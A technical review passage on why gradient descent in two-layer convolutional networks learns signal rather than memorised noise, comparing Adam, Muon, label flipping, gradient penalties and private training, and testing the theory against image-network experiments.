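The proposed explanation is that the wrongly labelled hard-only examples come to dominate the gradient. By this stage, the mixed examples have little loss left because they contain the easy signal. About half of the hard-only examples are wrongly labelled, so the remaining loss pushes the coefficient of the hard signal back towards zero. This is worse than ordinary label noise, where the correctly labelled majority keeps γ above zero.

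In their simulation, 30% of inputs were hard-only and the weak model reached 85.1% accuracy, so guessing on those inputs explains nearly all its errors. They trained the strong model on 75, 2,000 and 20,000 examples, which put the deciding quantity at about 0.5, 13.5 and 135. With 75 examples it did about as well as the weak model, and with 2,000 it did better. With 20,000 it was almost perfect early in training and then deteriorated. The run with 2,000 examples strictly violates the condition that noise dominates, so the change between the two kinds of behaviour seems to come later than the theory requires.

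A test with pairs of handwritten digits, some of them dimmed to 2% of their brightness, gave a similar but weaker pattern. The strong model was 1.4 percentage points worse than its teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. The standard deviation over five runs was between 1 and 4 points, so the drop from 2.4 to 0.7 could be chance.

### Labels that no linear rule can predict

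In the data of Oh and colleagues, a linear rule can still use the easy signals. Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, remove these as well. They take two perpendicular vectors a and b, and the signal patch holds one of four combinations:

- a + b or −a − b, with label +1
- a − b or −a + b, with label −1

The label depends on whether a and b have the same sign, a relation called XOR (exclusive or). An input and its negative are equally likely and have the same label, so every linear rule is right exactly half the time.

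A plain ReLU network solves the problem by using different neurons for different parts of each class. We first assume that a and b have equal length, which makes u = a + b and v = a − b perpendicular. A neuron in the positive group that starts with a positive correlation with u responds to u but has zero slope on −u, so gradient descent moves it further towards u. A neuron that starts with a negative correlation moves towards −u, and together the two kinds of neuron respond to the whole class. The negative group learns v and −v in the same way.

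This reduces the signal's contribution to the output to a quarter of what it was, because only a quarter of the examples push each neuron along its signal, compared with half in the basic model, and only half the neurons in a group respond to a given signal patch. The break-even length of the signal therefore doubles, from 3.8 to about 7.5 in the running example, but the form of the threshold doesn't change. Meng and colleagues prove that the test error of gradient descent comes close to the lowest possible value if n‖μ‖⁴ is above a constant times σ_p⁴d, and stays a constant amount above that value if n‖μ‖⁴ is below a smaller constant times σ_p⁴d. Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal patch.

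If a and b have different lengths, u and v overlap, and learning becomes harder. Let θ be the angle between u and v. An example with signal patch v and label −1 now pushes a positive neuron away from u, cos θ times as strongly as one with signal patch u pulls it closer. The proof shows that no example's weight g_i is ever much more than twice another's. The pull is therefore stronger whenever cos θ is below 1/2, the range the theorem covers.

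A second theorem allows u and v to be nearly parallel, with 1 − cos θ as small as about 1/√n. Its proof needs much finer control of the weights g_i, so it replaces them with idealised weights that depend only on each example's noise and the neurons that example activates at the start of training. The idealised weights are independent across examples, so their sums over large groups are predictable to within a relative error of about 1/√n.

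The condition for success in this theorem compares ‖μ‖⁴(1 − cos θ)² with m²σ_p⁴d and doesn't contain n. Meng and colleagues attribute the absence of n to the initialisation, which is larger than in the first theorem and proportional to n. The learned signal also grows in proportion to n. On a new input, the main interference with this signal is the random response of the starting weights, so n cancels.

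The simulations support the first formula even where its theorem doesn't apply. With cos θ = 0.8 and 10% of labels flipped, Meng and colleagues varied n, d and the signal length. They plotted test accuracy using the combinations that should matter as axes, such as n and σ_p⁴d/‖μ‖⁴. The contours were straight lines, as predicted. This tests the exponents more directly than the heat map of Kou and colleagues, whose axes were the signal length and the dimension.

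Meng and colleagues' theorem requires d to be at least of order n², so it can't apply to any data set with n larger than d. It therefore doesn't support their comparison with kernel methods. They say that when the signal and σ_p both have constant size, their result implies success once n is much larger than d, whereas kernel methods need more than d² examples on a related problem. They call this comparison informal because the data models differ.

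### Noise that depends on the class

Xu and Chen study plain ReLU networks with K classes where, unlike in the settings so far, the noise patch carries information about the label. An input from class k has a signal patch u_k and a noise patch A_kζ, where ζ is a vector of independent random numbers, symmetric around zero, and A_k is a fixed matrix that determines the directions in which the noise varies for that class. The noise is perpendicular to all the signals, and its average is zero in every class.

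Let N_k be the number of training examples in class k, and let V_kj be the average squared inner product between a noise patch from class k and an independent one from class j. If the noise has the same variance σ_p² in every direction and every class, V_kj = σ_p⁴d. The theorem gives two ways to classify new inputs from class k correctly.

The first uses the signal. If N_k²‖u_k‖⁴ is large compared with N_j·V_kj for every other class j, the error is at most a sum over the other classes of terms

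exp(−c·N_k²‖u_k‖⁴/(N_j·V_kj))

where c is a constant.

The second way uses the memorised noise, and it applies only to unusual inputs, those whose noise patch gets a response at least about L times the typical size from the neurons of its own class. For these the terms are

exp(−c·L²·N_k·V_kk/(N_j·V_kj))

which are small if noise patches overlap much more within class k than between classes. If both ratios are small, the error stays above a constant.

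Noise can help even when it is as likely to point one way as the other. In an extreme case, the noise in car pictures varies mainly along a direction e_1, and in cat pictures mainly along e_2. Most car pictures then have a noise patch close to a positive or negative multiple of e_1. These are the XOR data of Meng and colleagues with random lengths, and a ReLU network can learn them in the same way, with some neurons for each sign. A linear rule can't learn them because the two signs cancel. Here the network memorises a second signal in the noise patch.

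Increasing the size of every class by the same factor improves the first bound but doesn't change the second, which depends only on the ratio N_k/N_j. If only class j grows, the second bound gets worse for class k. Xu and Chen use this to explain an earlier finding that removing examples of a majority group can reduce errors on a minority group. However, a worse upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself rises.

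The second result is also limited because it selects unusual inputs by how strongly the correct class's neurons respond after training, which already favours the correct answer. The bound shows that the other classes' neurons rarely respond even more strongly, but it doesn't identify in advance which inputs will benefit.

The synthetic experiments avoid this problem because they measure accuracy on ordinary test data. Xu and Chen used five classes, d = 1,000 and 100 examples per class. For each class, they adjusted the strength of the noise in one direction and left it equal in the other directions. When the overlap within classes was large enough relative to the overlap between classes, the network was almost perfectly accurate even with a signal close to zero. With a negligible signal, accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 200 examples per class, as the second bound predicts.

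Xu and Chen scored real training images by estimating how much each adds to the overlap within its class. The highest-scoring images were unusual, such as scrawled digits. Removing them reduced test accuracy more than removing low-scoring images did, both on MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. This fits their account, but it would also happen if the unusual images carried rare signals of the kind Shen and colleagues describe. The network can't learn a rare signal if its few examples are removed, whether or not memorised noise helps.

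## Whether the preference belongs to gradient descent or to the data

All three explanations concern gradient descent. We can test how much of the preference comes from the update rule by changing the rule while keeping the data and network fixed. Zou and colleagues did this with Adam and found that the same network learned the noise patches instead of the signal.

### Euclidean length against number of coordinates

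For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate η. If the gradient changes slowly, the ratio is close to +1 or −1, so every weight moves by about η, whether its gradient is large or tiny. Sign descent does exactly this:

w ← w − η·sgn(gradient)

Zou and colleagues carry out their proof for sign descent and then extend it to Adam.

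Under gradient descent, a patch raises its own correlation in proportion to its squared Euclidean length, and the contributions of different examples add up. Under sign descent, a patch raises its correlation by η times the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. The number of examples no longer matters, because a coordinate moves the same distance whether one example pushes it or 100 push it in the same direction.

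The data of Zou and colleagues make this difference large. The signal vector has a single nonzero coordinate, of size 1. A noise patch has Gaussian values in s randomly chosen other coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Their simulation uses 200 examples, s = 100 and σ_p = 0.1, which gives these figures:

| | Signal patch | Noise patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero coordinates | 1 | about 100 |
| Euclidean length | 1 | about 1 |
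| Sum of absolute values | 1 | about 8 |
| Examples that push a neuron along it | 100 | 1 |
| Relative early gain, gradient descent | 100 | 1 |
| Relative early gain, sign descent | 1 | 8 |

(The gains assume equal activation slopes and no overlap between noise patches.)

The margin explanation gives a similar contrast between Adam and gradient descent. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that Adam, on a linear model, converges to the rule with the largest margin relative to its largest single weight. If no weight may exceed c in size, the best rule sets all the useful weights to ±c. The signal then contributes c to the margin and the noise about 8c. Gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weights, and the ratio of the signal's contribution to the noise's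 is then n·SNR², or 200 to 1.

### How the signal turns negative

In the simulation, the reversed copy of the signal in each noise patch, −αyμ, has α = 0.2. Leaving out weight decay, sign descent changes a neuron's signal correlation by +η or −η according to the sign of

Σ_i g_i [φ′(⟨w, y_i μ⟩) − α φ′(⟨w, ξ_i⟩)]

The first term comes from the signal patches and the second from the reversed copies. At the start the two slopes are similar in size and α is small, so the signal correlation rises by η per step. The noise correlations rise several times faster, so their slopes grow faster too. Eventually the second term outweighs the first, after which the signal correlation falls by η per step.

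With a cubic activation, the switch happens when the noise correlations are about √(2/α) times the signal correlation, assuming half of the matching noise patches activate the neuron. For α = 0.2, the factor is 3.2. In the simulation, both kinds of correlation start near 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.00005. If the noise patches didn't overlap, the signal correlation would start to fall after about 90 steps and drop below zero about 290 steps later.

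The reversed copy is small, but without it the signal correlation would keep rising throughout this stage. The network would then learn a little of the signal with the correct sign while fitting its training set through the noise. The plain ReLU results show that this can be enough to classify new inputs.

Weight decay doesn't undo the reversal. Once the network fits its training set, decay limits the size of the weights, but the noise correlations stay at constant size and the signal correlation stays negative or negligible. Zou and colleagues prove that full-batch Adam reaches zero training error but has a test error of at least 1/2, up to a term that vanishes as n grows. From the same starting weights, gradient descent also reaches zero training error, but its test error goes to zero.

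### The simulation

The gradient descent run described earlier comes from this simulation, which used n = 200, d = 1,000, q = 3 and m = 20. Zou and colleagues set σ_0 to 0.01 and the weight decay to 0.00001. They trained for 10,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.02 for gradient descent and 0.00005 for Adam, and tested on 10,000 new examples.

| | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0 | 0 |
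| Test error | 0 | 0.884 |

Under Adam, the best neuron's signal correlation rose for the first few steps, then fell and became negative. The noise curve, which shows the least memorised positive example, rose steadily and then levelled off, so the network had memorised every positive example.

A network that had learned only noise would be wrong about half the time. This network's error was 0.884, so it must have used the signal patch with the wrong sign.

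The simulation is far outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem takes s to be of order √d/n², which makes it unlikely that any two noise patches share a coordinate. With 200 examples and s = 100, d would have to be around 10¹³. In the simulation, each coordinate carries noise in about 20 examples, whose contributions partly cancel, so the noise correlations should grow more slowly than in the table. The signal still turned negative, which suggests that the mechanism works even when noise patches share coordinates.

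### The same signal in different coordinates

Rotating the data doesn't change what gradient descent learns, because lengths and angles stay the same and the random starting weights have no preferred direction. Sign descent depends on the coordinates, so rotation can change what it learns. To see how much, we return to the basic model with dense Gaussian noise, n = 200, d = 40,000, σ_p = 1, plain ReLU and a signal of length 8.

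On the first step of gradient descent, the signal correlation increases 0.16 times as much as a noise correlation. If the signal has equal size in all 40,000 coordinates, the ratio for sign descent is almost the same, about 0.17, because every coordinate of the gradient is then a sum of many small contributions and taking signs mostly rescales the whole step. If the entire signal lies in one coordinate, the ratio drops to about 0.0025 for sign descent but stays at 0.16 for gradient descent.

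The preference for the signal depends on both the data and the update rule, because the signal must be strong in the measure that the rule uses. Gradient descent uses Euclidean length and sums over the examples, which favors a vector that many examples share. Sign descent does about as well when the signal occupies as many coordinates as the noise, but much worse when the signal occupies only a few.

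The rule also matters only if training can reach more than one solution. Zou and colleagues show that for a linear model with logistic loss and any positive amount of weight decay, Adam and gradient descent reach almost the same weights, because the objective has a single minimum. In the network, the two methods reach different minima of the same objective.

### Adam with small batches

People usually run Adam on mini-batches, which are small random subsets of the training set, rather than on the full set at every step. Tang and colleagues repeat the earlier paper's analysis on nearly the same data with batches of B examples and get the opposite result when B is small.

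Every batch contains the signal, so the signal correlation can rise at every step, or about n/B times per pass through the data. Each noise patch appears in only one batch per pass. In the simulated data, sign descent therefore adds about η·n/B to the signal correlation per pass and about 8η to a noise correlation, and these are equal at a batch size of about 25. With smaller batches, the signal correlation again grows faster because the signal appears in every example, but the advantage now comes from the number of steps rather than the size of the gradient.

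Weight decay adds to this. While an example is out of the batch, the gradient in its noisy coordinates consists only of the tiny decay term. Adam rescales each coordinate, so once the earlier noise gradients have faded from its running averages, even this tiny gradient can move the weights back towards zero by nearly a full step. The network therefore loses what it memorised from a patch before that patch is in a batch again. In the theorem for small batches, no noise correlation ever exceeds roughly what a single step can add.

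Tang and colleagues prove that the test error goes to zero if n/B is at least of order log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant that Adam adds to its denominator. If B is a constant fraction of n, the test error stays at 1/2 or above, up to a vanishing term. They prove similar results for AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. Since its decay isn't amplified, AdamW needs smaller batches, with n/B well above both √n and sσ_p. The condition on sσ_p is the comparison above, because sσ_p is roughly the sum of the absolute values of a noise patch's entries.

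They also reran the simulation of Zou and colleagues for 10,000 passes:

| Batch size | Test error, Adam | Test error, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9545 | 0.5485 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every network had zero training error. (The networks with batches of 2 also took 50 times as many steps.)

This greatly narrows the earlier conclusion. Adam can still make a network learn noise from data on which gradient descent learns the signal, but the proof no longer applies to Adam as people normally use it. Tang and colleagues found that the test error of two image networks on CIFAR-10 rose sharply at large batch sizes. But they trained each network for 100 passes through the data, which is more than 300,000 steps at a batch size of 16 and only about 600 at 8,192, so some of the increase in error may come from too little training. They also acknowledge that some modern image networks train well with large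 batches.

Zou and colleagues set out to explain why Adam does worse than gradient descent on images, but that gap may have shrunk. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports that AdamW and gradient descent with momentum both average 92.37% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 over 20 runs of a small convolutional network.

### Muon and the shape of the noise

In the same comparison, Muon, now a common alternative to Adam, reaches 93.88%. Muon treats each layer's gradient as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of perpendicular components, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values to about one, so strong and weak components change the weights equally.

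In the patch network, this should remove some of the signal's advantage, since the signal's component of the gradient is strong because many examples contribute to it. No one seems to have proved a theorem about Muon for the two-patch ReLU network. The closest result concerns a linear classifier whose inputs are matrices. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) compares gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealised Muon without momentum. Each input is the label times a shared signal matrix, plus a noise matrix with a single component unique to that example. Some training labels are wrong, so the classifier must use the noise to fit them.

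The result depends on whether the noise matrices share a column direction. If they all do, their sum has only one component. Spectral descent gives that component no more weight than a component of the signal, while under gradient descent it grows with the strength of the noise. If the noise matrices point in different directions, their sum has about n components, and spectral descent gives each as much weight as a component of the signal.

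In a simulation with 100 examples and 45% of the labels flipped, Braun and colleagues compared a shared direction with separate directions, keeping everything else the same. With a shared direction, spectral descent was almost perfect on new inputs and gradient descent was close to guessing. With separate directions, gradient descent was clearly better. The noise vectors of the patch model also point in separate directions, which suggests that Muon would do worse than gradient descent there. But the simulation used a linear classifier, and a ReLU network could behave differently.

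When the noise components are exactly perpendicular, the direction spectral descent converges to contains no signal. Small chance overlaps between the noise components restore a little of it. This is enough for the test error to fall exponentially with n, because the response to fresh noise is even smaller. Braun and colleagues also show that a single step of spectral descent can fit the whole training set and predict better than the classifier that long training produces. Stopping early would therefore avoid much of the loss in predictive performance.

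Equal treatment can also help or hurt when two features both predict the label. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the digit. With a faint pixel, stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer, and its best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher than Muon's. With a bright pixel, Muon did better, because gradient descent learned the pixel first whereas Muon learned both features together.

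The evidence so far favours Muon on larger networks. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* that networks trained with Muon performed better on corrupted images and text. Losing gradient descent's preference for strong shared components therefore doesn't generally make a network worse.

### Flipping labels during training

Standard gradient descent fails when the signal is too weak, and theorists have modified it in several ways to help. Huang and colleagues, for example, flip each label with probability p, independently at every step.

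To see how this limits the noise coefficients, write F for the margin of example i and z for the correlation of a neuron in its group with its noise patch. With squared ReLU, each step changes the noise coefficient by

(2η/nm)·‖ξ_i‖²·z multiplied by 1/(1 + e^F), if the label is not flipped, or by −1/(1 + e^(−F)), if it is.

As the network fits the example, F grows, the upward push shrinks towards zero and the downward push grows towards its maximum. The two balance on average at F = log((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 for p = 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent has no downward push, so the noise coefficient keeps growing slowly.

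The pushes on the signal would also cancel if every example stayed exactly at this balance, but they don't quite, because both coefficients grow and shrink by percentages. In Huang and colleagues' simulation settings, an ordinary step at the balance point raises a noise correlation by about 1.25%, and a flipped one lowers it by about 11%. Nine rises and one fall leave the correlation slightly below where it started, so F settles a little lower and the average push on the signal stays slightly positive. The pushes from all examples of a class add up, so this small surplus lets the signal grow, as it does with oscillation under large learning rates.

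By this estimate, the signal grows slowly when the steps are small. In Huang and colleagues' proof, it grows exponentially during this stage, at a rate of order η‖μ‖²/m, which seems hard to reconcile with an average push so close to zero. Their simulation still supports the outcome. The training loss hovered around 0.5, the noise coefficients stopped growing, the signal coefficient kept rising, and test accuracy improved steadily. In further runs with SNRs from 0.03 to 0.10 and 100 to 700 examples, ordinary gradient descent failed when the SNR was below order 1/√n, and label flipping worked over a wider range.

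### Penalising each example's gradient

Meng, Cao and Zou (2023), in *Per-Example Gradient Regularization Improves Learning Signals from Noisy Data*, act on the noise coefficients more directly by adding a penalty to the loss equal to λ/2 times the average squared length of the individual examples' gradients. They also use squared ReLU.

A long noise patch produces a long gradient, so the penalty affects it most. Early in training, when every g_i is near 1/2, the penalty multiplies the growth of the two coefficients by

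1 − λ‖μ‖²/m for the signal, and 1 − λ‖ξ_i‖²/m for the noise.

The subtracted term in the second factor suppresses the noise correlations. If λ lies between m/(σ_p²d) and m/‖μ‖², the noise factor is negative and the signal factor is positive, so the noise correlations shrink while the signal correlation grows.

With n = 200, d = 40,000, σ_p = 1, m = 20 and a signal of length 8, λ can be between 0.0005 and 0.31. Meng and colleagues set λ to 1/(σ_p√d), which is 0.005 here. The signal then grows at 98% of its normal speed, and the noise correlations shrink nine times as fast as they would otherwise have grown.

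Penalising the squared length of the average gradient works less well. Averaging reduces each training example's noise by a factor of n but leaves the shared signal almost intact, so λ would have to be about n times larger to reverse the growth of the noise. In the example, λ would have to lie between 0.1 and 0.6. Meng and colleagues used the same λ for both penalties in their simulation, and this one failed. A larger λ might have made it work, but the range of suitable values is much narrower than for the other penalty.

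The penalty would also interfere with fitting the training set, so Meng and colleagues switch it off once the signal is large enough to dominate the rest of training. They prove that the test error is then at most one over a polynomial in n. Their lower bound on test error without the penalty is only 1/201, or about 0.5%, so on its own it is weak evidence that the penalty is needed. Huang and colleagues' bound of 0.24 for squared ReLU is stronger evidence against ordinary gradient descent.

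The simulation used 20 examples, d = 400, m = 10, a signal of length 1 and λ = 0.01. Test accuracy approached 100% at every noise level with the penalty, but only at σ_p = 0.1 without it. It is unclear whether the output weights were ±1/m, as in the stated model, or ±1, as in the paper's introduction. At σ_p = 1, the subtracted term for the noise is 0.4 with weights of ±1/m, which would slow noise learning without reversing it, and 4 with weights of ±1.

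### Adding noise to the gradient

Differentially private gradient descent adds fresh Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step, to limit how much anyone can infer about a single training example from the trained network. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, no term in the update suppresses the noise coefficients, so the added noise helps for a reason other than preventing memorisation.

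With that paper's activation, ordinary gradient descent leaves the correlation with a weak signal below the threshold ϱ, where the slope is small. The added noise makes every weight follow a random walk. After t steps, noise with standard deviation σ_b has shifted the signal correlation by a random amount of about ησ_b√t·‖μ‖. Once this shift exceeds ϱ, some neuron in each group responds to the signal with slope 1, and the signal correlation grows as it would with plain ReLU.

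The random walk moves the noise correlations further than the signal correlation, because noise patches have larger norm. But the noise correlations would have passed the threshold anyway, so the walk helps only signal learning. The effect is similar to starting with a larger σ_0.

Training has to stop early because the random walk also makes the network respond more and more strongly to fresh noise patches. With suitable settings, the test error is at most 0.01 after about m/(η‖μ‖²) steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the SNR must lie between 1/√n and n^(−1/q), which is about 0.07 to 0.17 for n = 200 and q = 3. Above this range, ordinary gradient descent also learns the signal, and below it, the privacy guarantee becomes too weak.

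In a simulation with 1,000 examples, d = 2,000 and a signal of length 1, private and ordinary gradient descent were both almost perfect at σ_p = 0.1. At σ_p = 0.5, private gradient descent reached 95% test accuracy and ordinary gradient descent reached 75%.

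## What image networks show

Most of the evidence so far comes from synthetic data with a known signal vector. Photographs have no such vector, so researchers have tested particular predictions of the theory on image networks. The best-known tests date from 2020 and 2021 and used networks that are small by current standards. Later work has followed up on some of these tests and measured what real patches look like.

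### An object on a noisy background

In *Local Signal Adaptivity* (2021), Karp, Winston and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 photographs to 16 by 16 pixels and placed each on a 32-by-32 background, so three quarters of every input was irrelevant to the label. They compared a ten-layer WideResNet, a wide convolutional network, with its neural tangent kernel, whose random features stay fixed during training. The table shows how much of its noise-free test accuracy each model kept when the background was strongest.

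| Task | Background | Trained network | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | Photographs of plants | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Four kinds of vehicle | Photographs of animals | 97.3% | 76.4% |
| Animal or vehicle | Photographs of plants | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Animal or vehicle | Gaussian noise | 96.8% | 85.5% |

Even without noise, the kernel was less accurate on ten classes, so it might have been more sensitive to noise for some other reason. But in a similar test with handwritten digits, the kernel matched a small convolutional network without noise and still lost more accuracy as the noise grew. Making the kernel much wider did not prevent this.

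Karp and colleagues explain the gap with a patch model that has one signal patch and k noise patches. Their network has a single filter and a trainable threshold. It sets responses smaller than the threshold to zero and shrinks larger ones by the threshold. During training, the filter turns towards the signal and the threshold rises.

Suppose there are 1,000 noise patches, the signal has length 1 and σ_p is 0.22, the noise level their formula gives. A linear rule along the signal direction sums the noise from every patch. This total has a standard deviation of about 6.9, so the rule is right only 56% of the time. If each patch instead contributes only the amount by which it exceeds a threshold of 0.8, the signal still contributes 0.2. Only about one input in five has a noise patch that passes the threshold, usually by less than 0.1.

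With the threshold, plain ReLU has a flat region near zero, much like Allen-Zhu and Li's smoothed ReLU. Many practical networks have trainable biases that can act as thresholds, which weakens the objection that the race theorems assume activations nobody uses. Karp and colleagues also found that as they trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, a smaller share of its neurons responded to each image.

Their theorem does not address memorisation, however. It assumes fresh examples at every step, so the network never trains on the same noise patch twice. The photograph experiments did use a fixed training set, but we can't tell from test accuracy whether the network ignored the training backgrounds or memorised them harmlessly, as a plain ReLU network would.

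Methods other than gradient descent on neurons can also find the object. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a kernel method that learns features. The method fits the training set, finds which directions within a patch change its output most, stretches all patches along those directions and fits again. On two of the tasks from Karp and colleagues, it far outperformed the fixed kernel, as did a convolutional network. The experiments therefore support feature learning in general more than any one of the three explanations.

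Feature learning also helps less without an added noisy background. On ordinary CIFAR-10, Beaglehole and colleagues measured 67.7% accuracy for the fixed kernel, 68.0% for the feature-learning kernel and 64.9% for a three-layer convolutional network. On photographs of house numbers, the fixed kernel reached 81.4%, the best feature-learning kernel 87.3% and the convolutional network 84.5%.

### Neurons that keep their feature

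In the race, a small lead at the start decides what a neuron learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, prove something similar for a ReLU network trained on sparse mixtures of many perpendicular features, with a threshold that they raise by hand early in training. If a neuron starts with an unusually high correlation with exactly one feature, and with the right sign, that correlation outgrows the others and remains the largest for the rest of training. They call this winning a lottery ticket, and illustrate it with AlexNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10.

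A neuron can keep its feature without keeping its starting weights. For most neurons in AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-34, Allen-Zhu and Li found a cosine of about 0.2 or less between the trained and starting weights, which is about what the theory predicts. A first-layer filter in AlexNet has 3 × 11 × 11 = 363 weights. In that many dimensions, a winning neuron starts with a cosine of only about √(2 log 363 / 363) = 0.18 with its feature. If it ends up pointing exactly along the feature, its cosine with its starting weights is also 0.18.

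The low cosine doesn't prove the theory either, since two unrelated vectors of this dimension typically have a cosine of about 0.05. Early alignment could also produce neurons that keep their direction, because small plain ReLU neurons turn first and grow afterwards. A stronger test would be to predict each neuron's final feature from its starting weights and count how often the prediction is right.

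In this theory, each neuron mostly specialises in one feature, as in the race, but also picks up a little of every other feature, because all the features correlate slightly with the label. This weak mixture makes it a little like a plain ReLU neuron. The small amounts hardly affect ordinary inputs, but they add up if someone shifts an image slightly along all the features at once. This could explain why a ResNet-34 with 93.9% accuracy on ordinary images got every attacked image wrong.

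### Ten networks against one

According to the multi-view theorem, networks with different starting weights miss different features, so averaging their outputs should reduce errors. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies each of several ResNets on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and averaged the copies' outputs. The table gives test accuracy for three of these ResNets.

| | ResNet-34 | ResNet-28-2 | ResNet-28-10 |
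|---|---|---|---|
| One network, on average | 71.7% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| Ten networks, outputs averaged | 76.9% | 81.1% | 84.7% |
| Several networks joined and trained as one | 68.9% | 73.2% | 81.8% |
| One network trained to copy the average | 73.7% | 79.0% | 83.8% |

(The joined network consists of ten copies, except for ResNet-28-10, where memory allowed only four.)

Joining the networks and training them as one helped little or not at all, so size alone doesn't explain the gain from averaging. The accuracies of the ten copies had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 points, which rules out a few badly trained networks as the cause. Fixed kernels behaved differently. For one of them, averaging ten raised accuracy from 31.9% to 38.3%, but training all ten jointly gave 41.5%, and a single kernel trained to copy the average gained nothing. A kernel improves when it has more random features,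 whereas a network seems able to learn the missing features but doesn't do so from the labels alone.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that averaging networks generally didn't help on synthetic, Gaussian-like data, even though the accuracies of individual networks varied more there than on photographs. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that averaging helps by removing the different random mistakes each network makes. So the gain on photographs depends on something in their structure, though not necessarily on distinct features such as wheels and headlights.

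If a class has two equally likely features, the chance that ten networks all learn the same one is 1 in 512, so averaging should remove nearly every error caused by a missing feature. Averaging reduced the error of ResNet-28-2 from 23.6% to 18.9%, so by this estimate missing features account for only about a fifth of a single network's errors.

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for multiple features inside a trained network. An intermediate layer's output is a set of channels, each holding one filter's responses across the image. They froze a ResNet up to such a layer and trained new networks on its output. Each new network received either all the channels, an eighth of them, or averages over groups of eight. Both ResNets below have 64 channels at that layer.

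| Input to the new networks | Wider ResNet, one network | Wider ResNet, ten averaged | Narrower ResNet, one network | Narrower ResNet, ten averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All channels | 79.1% | 82.6% | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| An eighth of the channels | 76.9% | 82.2% | 69.2% | 78.2% |
| Averages of eight channels | 77.5% | 81.7% | 68.9% | 72.9% |

They regard the small drops in the ensembles' accuracy as strong evidence that images contain several features, each of which is enough to classify many of them. But the drops would also be small if many channels carried overlapping information about one feature, because discarding most of those channels would remove little information. The last row also fits their claim poorly, because the narrower ResNet's ensemble lost almost seven points of accuracy when the channels were averaged.

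### How real patches are arranged

None of these experiments tests the assumption the proofs rely on most, that noise patches are nearly perpendicular because the dimension is far larger than the number of examples. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, measured ten million patches of 3 by 3 pixels from CIFAR-10. Each patch has 27 numbers, and three directions account for 90% of the variance. By a rough estimate, the cosine between two such patches is typically at least 0.5 in absolute value, compared with 0.005 for the noise patches in the worked example, where d = 40,000.

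A 3-by-3 patch is much smaller than a hedge, but larger patches also vary in relatively few ways. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of patches, which is roughly the number of independent ways a patch can change into similar ones. It grew slowly with patch size. Even after they rescaled the patches so that every direction had about the same variance, it was only about a tenth of the number of values in a patch, or around 11 for a 6-by-6 colour patch. Whole CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and Liang and colleagues needed just over 100 directions to capture 90% of their variance.

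The theorem for plain ReLU requires d to be at least of order n². A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Even if the whole photograph were one noise patch and all its values varied independently, the condition would allow only about 390 training examples, ignoring constants, compared with the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Some simulations produced the predicted behaviour well outside the theorems' range, but they used independent Gaussian noise, so they can't show what happens when patches overlap this much.

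In the patch model, a memorised noise patch is useless on new inputs. Patches from real photographs resemble patches in many other photographs, so memorising them can be a good way to obtain useful features. Thiry and colleagues used 2,048 random patches from the training images, rescaled, as fixed filters and trained only a classifier on top. This model reached 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, within 0.1 points of the same model with trained filters. In a larger version, replacing the patches with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 78.6%.

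Overlap may also make memorisation harder. Liang and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks at points where the loss is flat enough for gradient descent to remain stable. They prove that such a network can still fit arbitrary labels if each example has a patch that one neuron can separate from all the others. The noise patches in the basic model are easy to separate this way. When many patches are close together, a neuron that responds to one usually responds to many others, so using it to fit one label changes the output on other examples.

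In one experiment, two networks of the same width were trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy targets, using full-batch gradient descent. The network with 3-by-3 filters stopped improving near the noise level, while the fully connected network went on to fit the noise. This suggests that a network can leave noise unlearned for reasons other than learning the signal faster. But each neuron in the fully connected network had more than 100 times as many input weights, so its greater capacity could also explain the difference.

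### Patches as outputs of deeper layers

One possible reply is that the model's patches stand for the outputs of deeper layers rather than pixels, a reading Karp and colleagues explicitly allow. Some filters in ResNet-50 take 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 numbers at each position, and far more vectors can be perpendicular to each other in 4,608 dimensions than in 27.

Researchers have measured parts of this geometry. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) found that in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs, the variance of a layer's outputs along the k-th highest-variance direction was roughly proportional to 1/k. If 512 channels followed this rule exactly, their outputs would overlap about as much as random vectors in 28 dimensions. Earlier, *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) found that several layers effectively used far fewer dimensions than they had channels.

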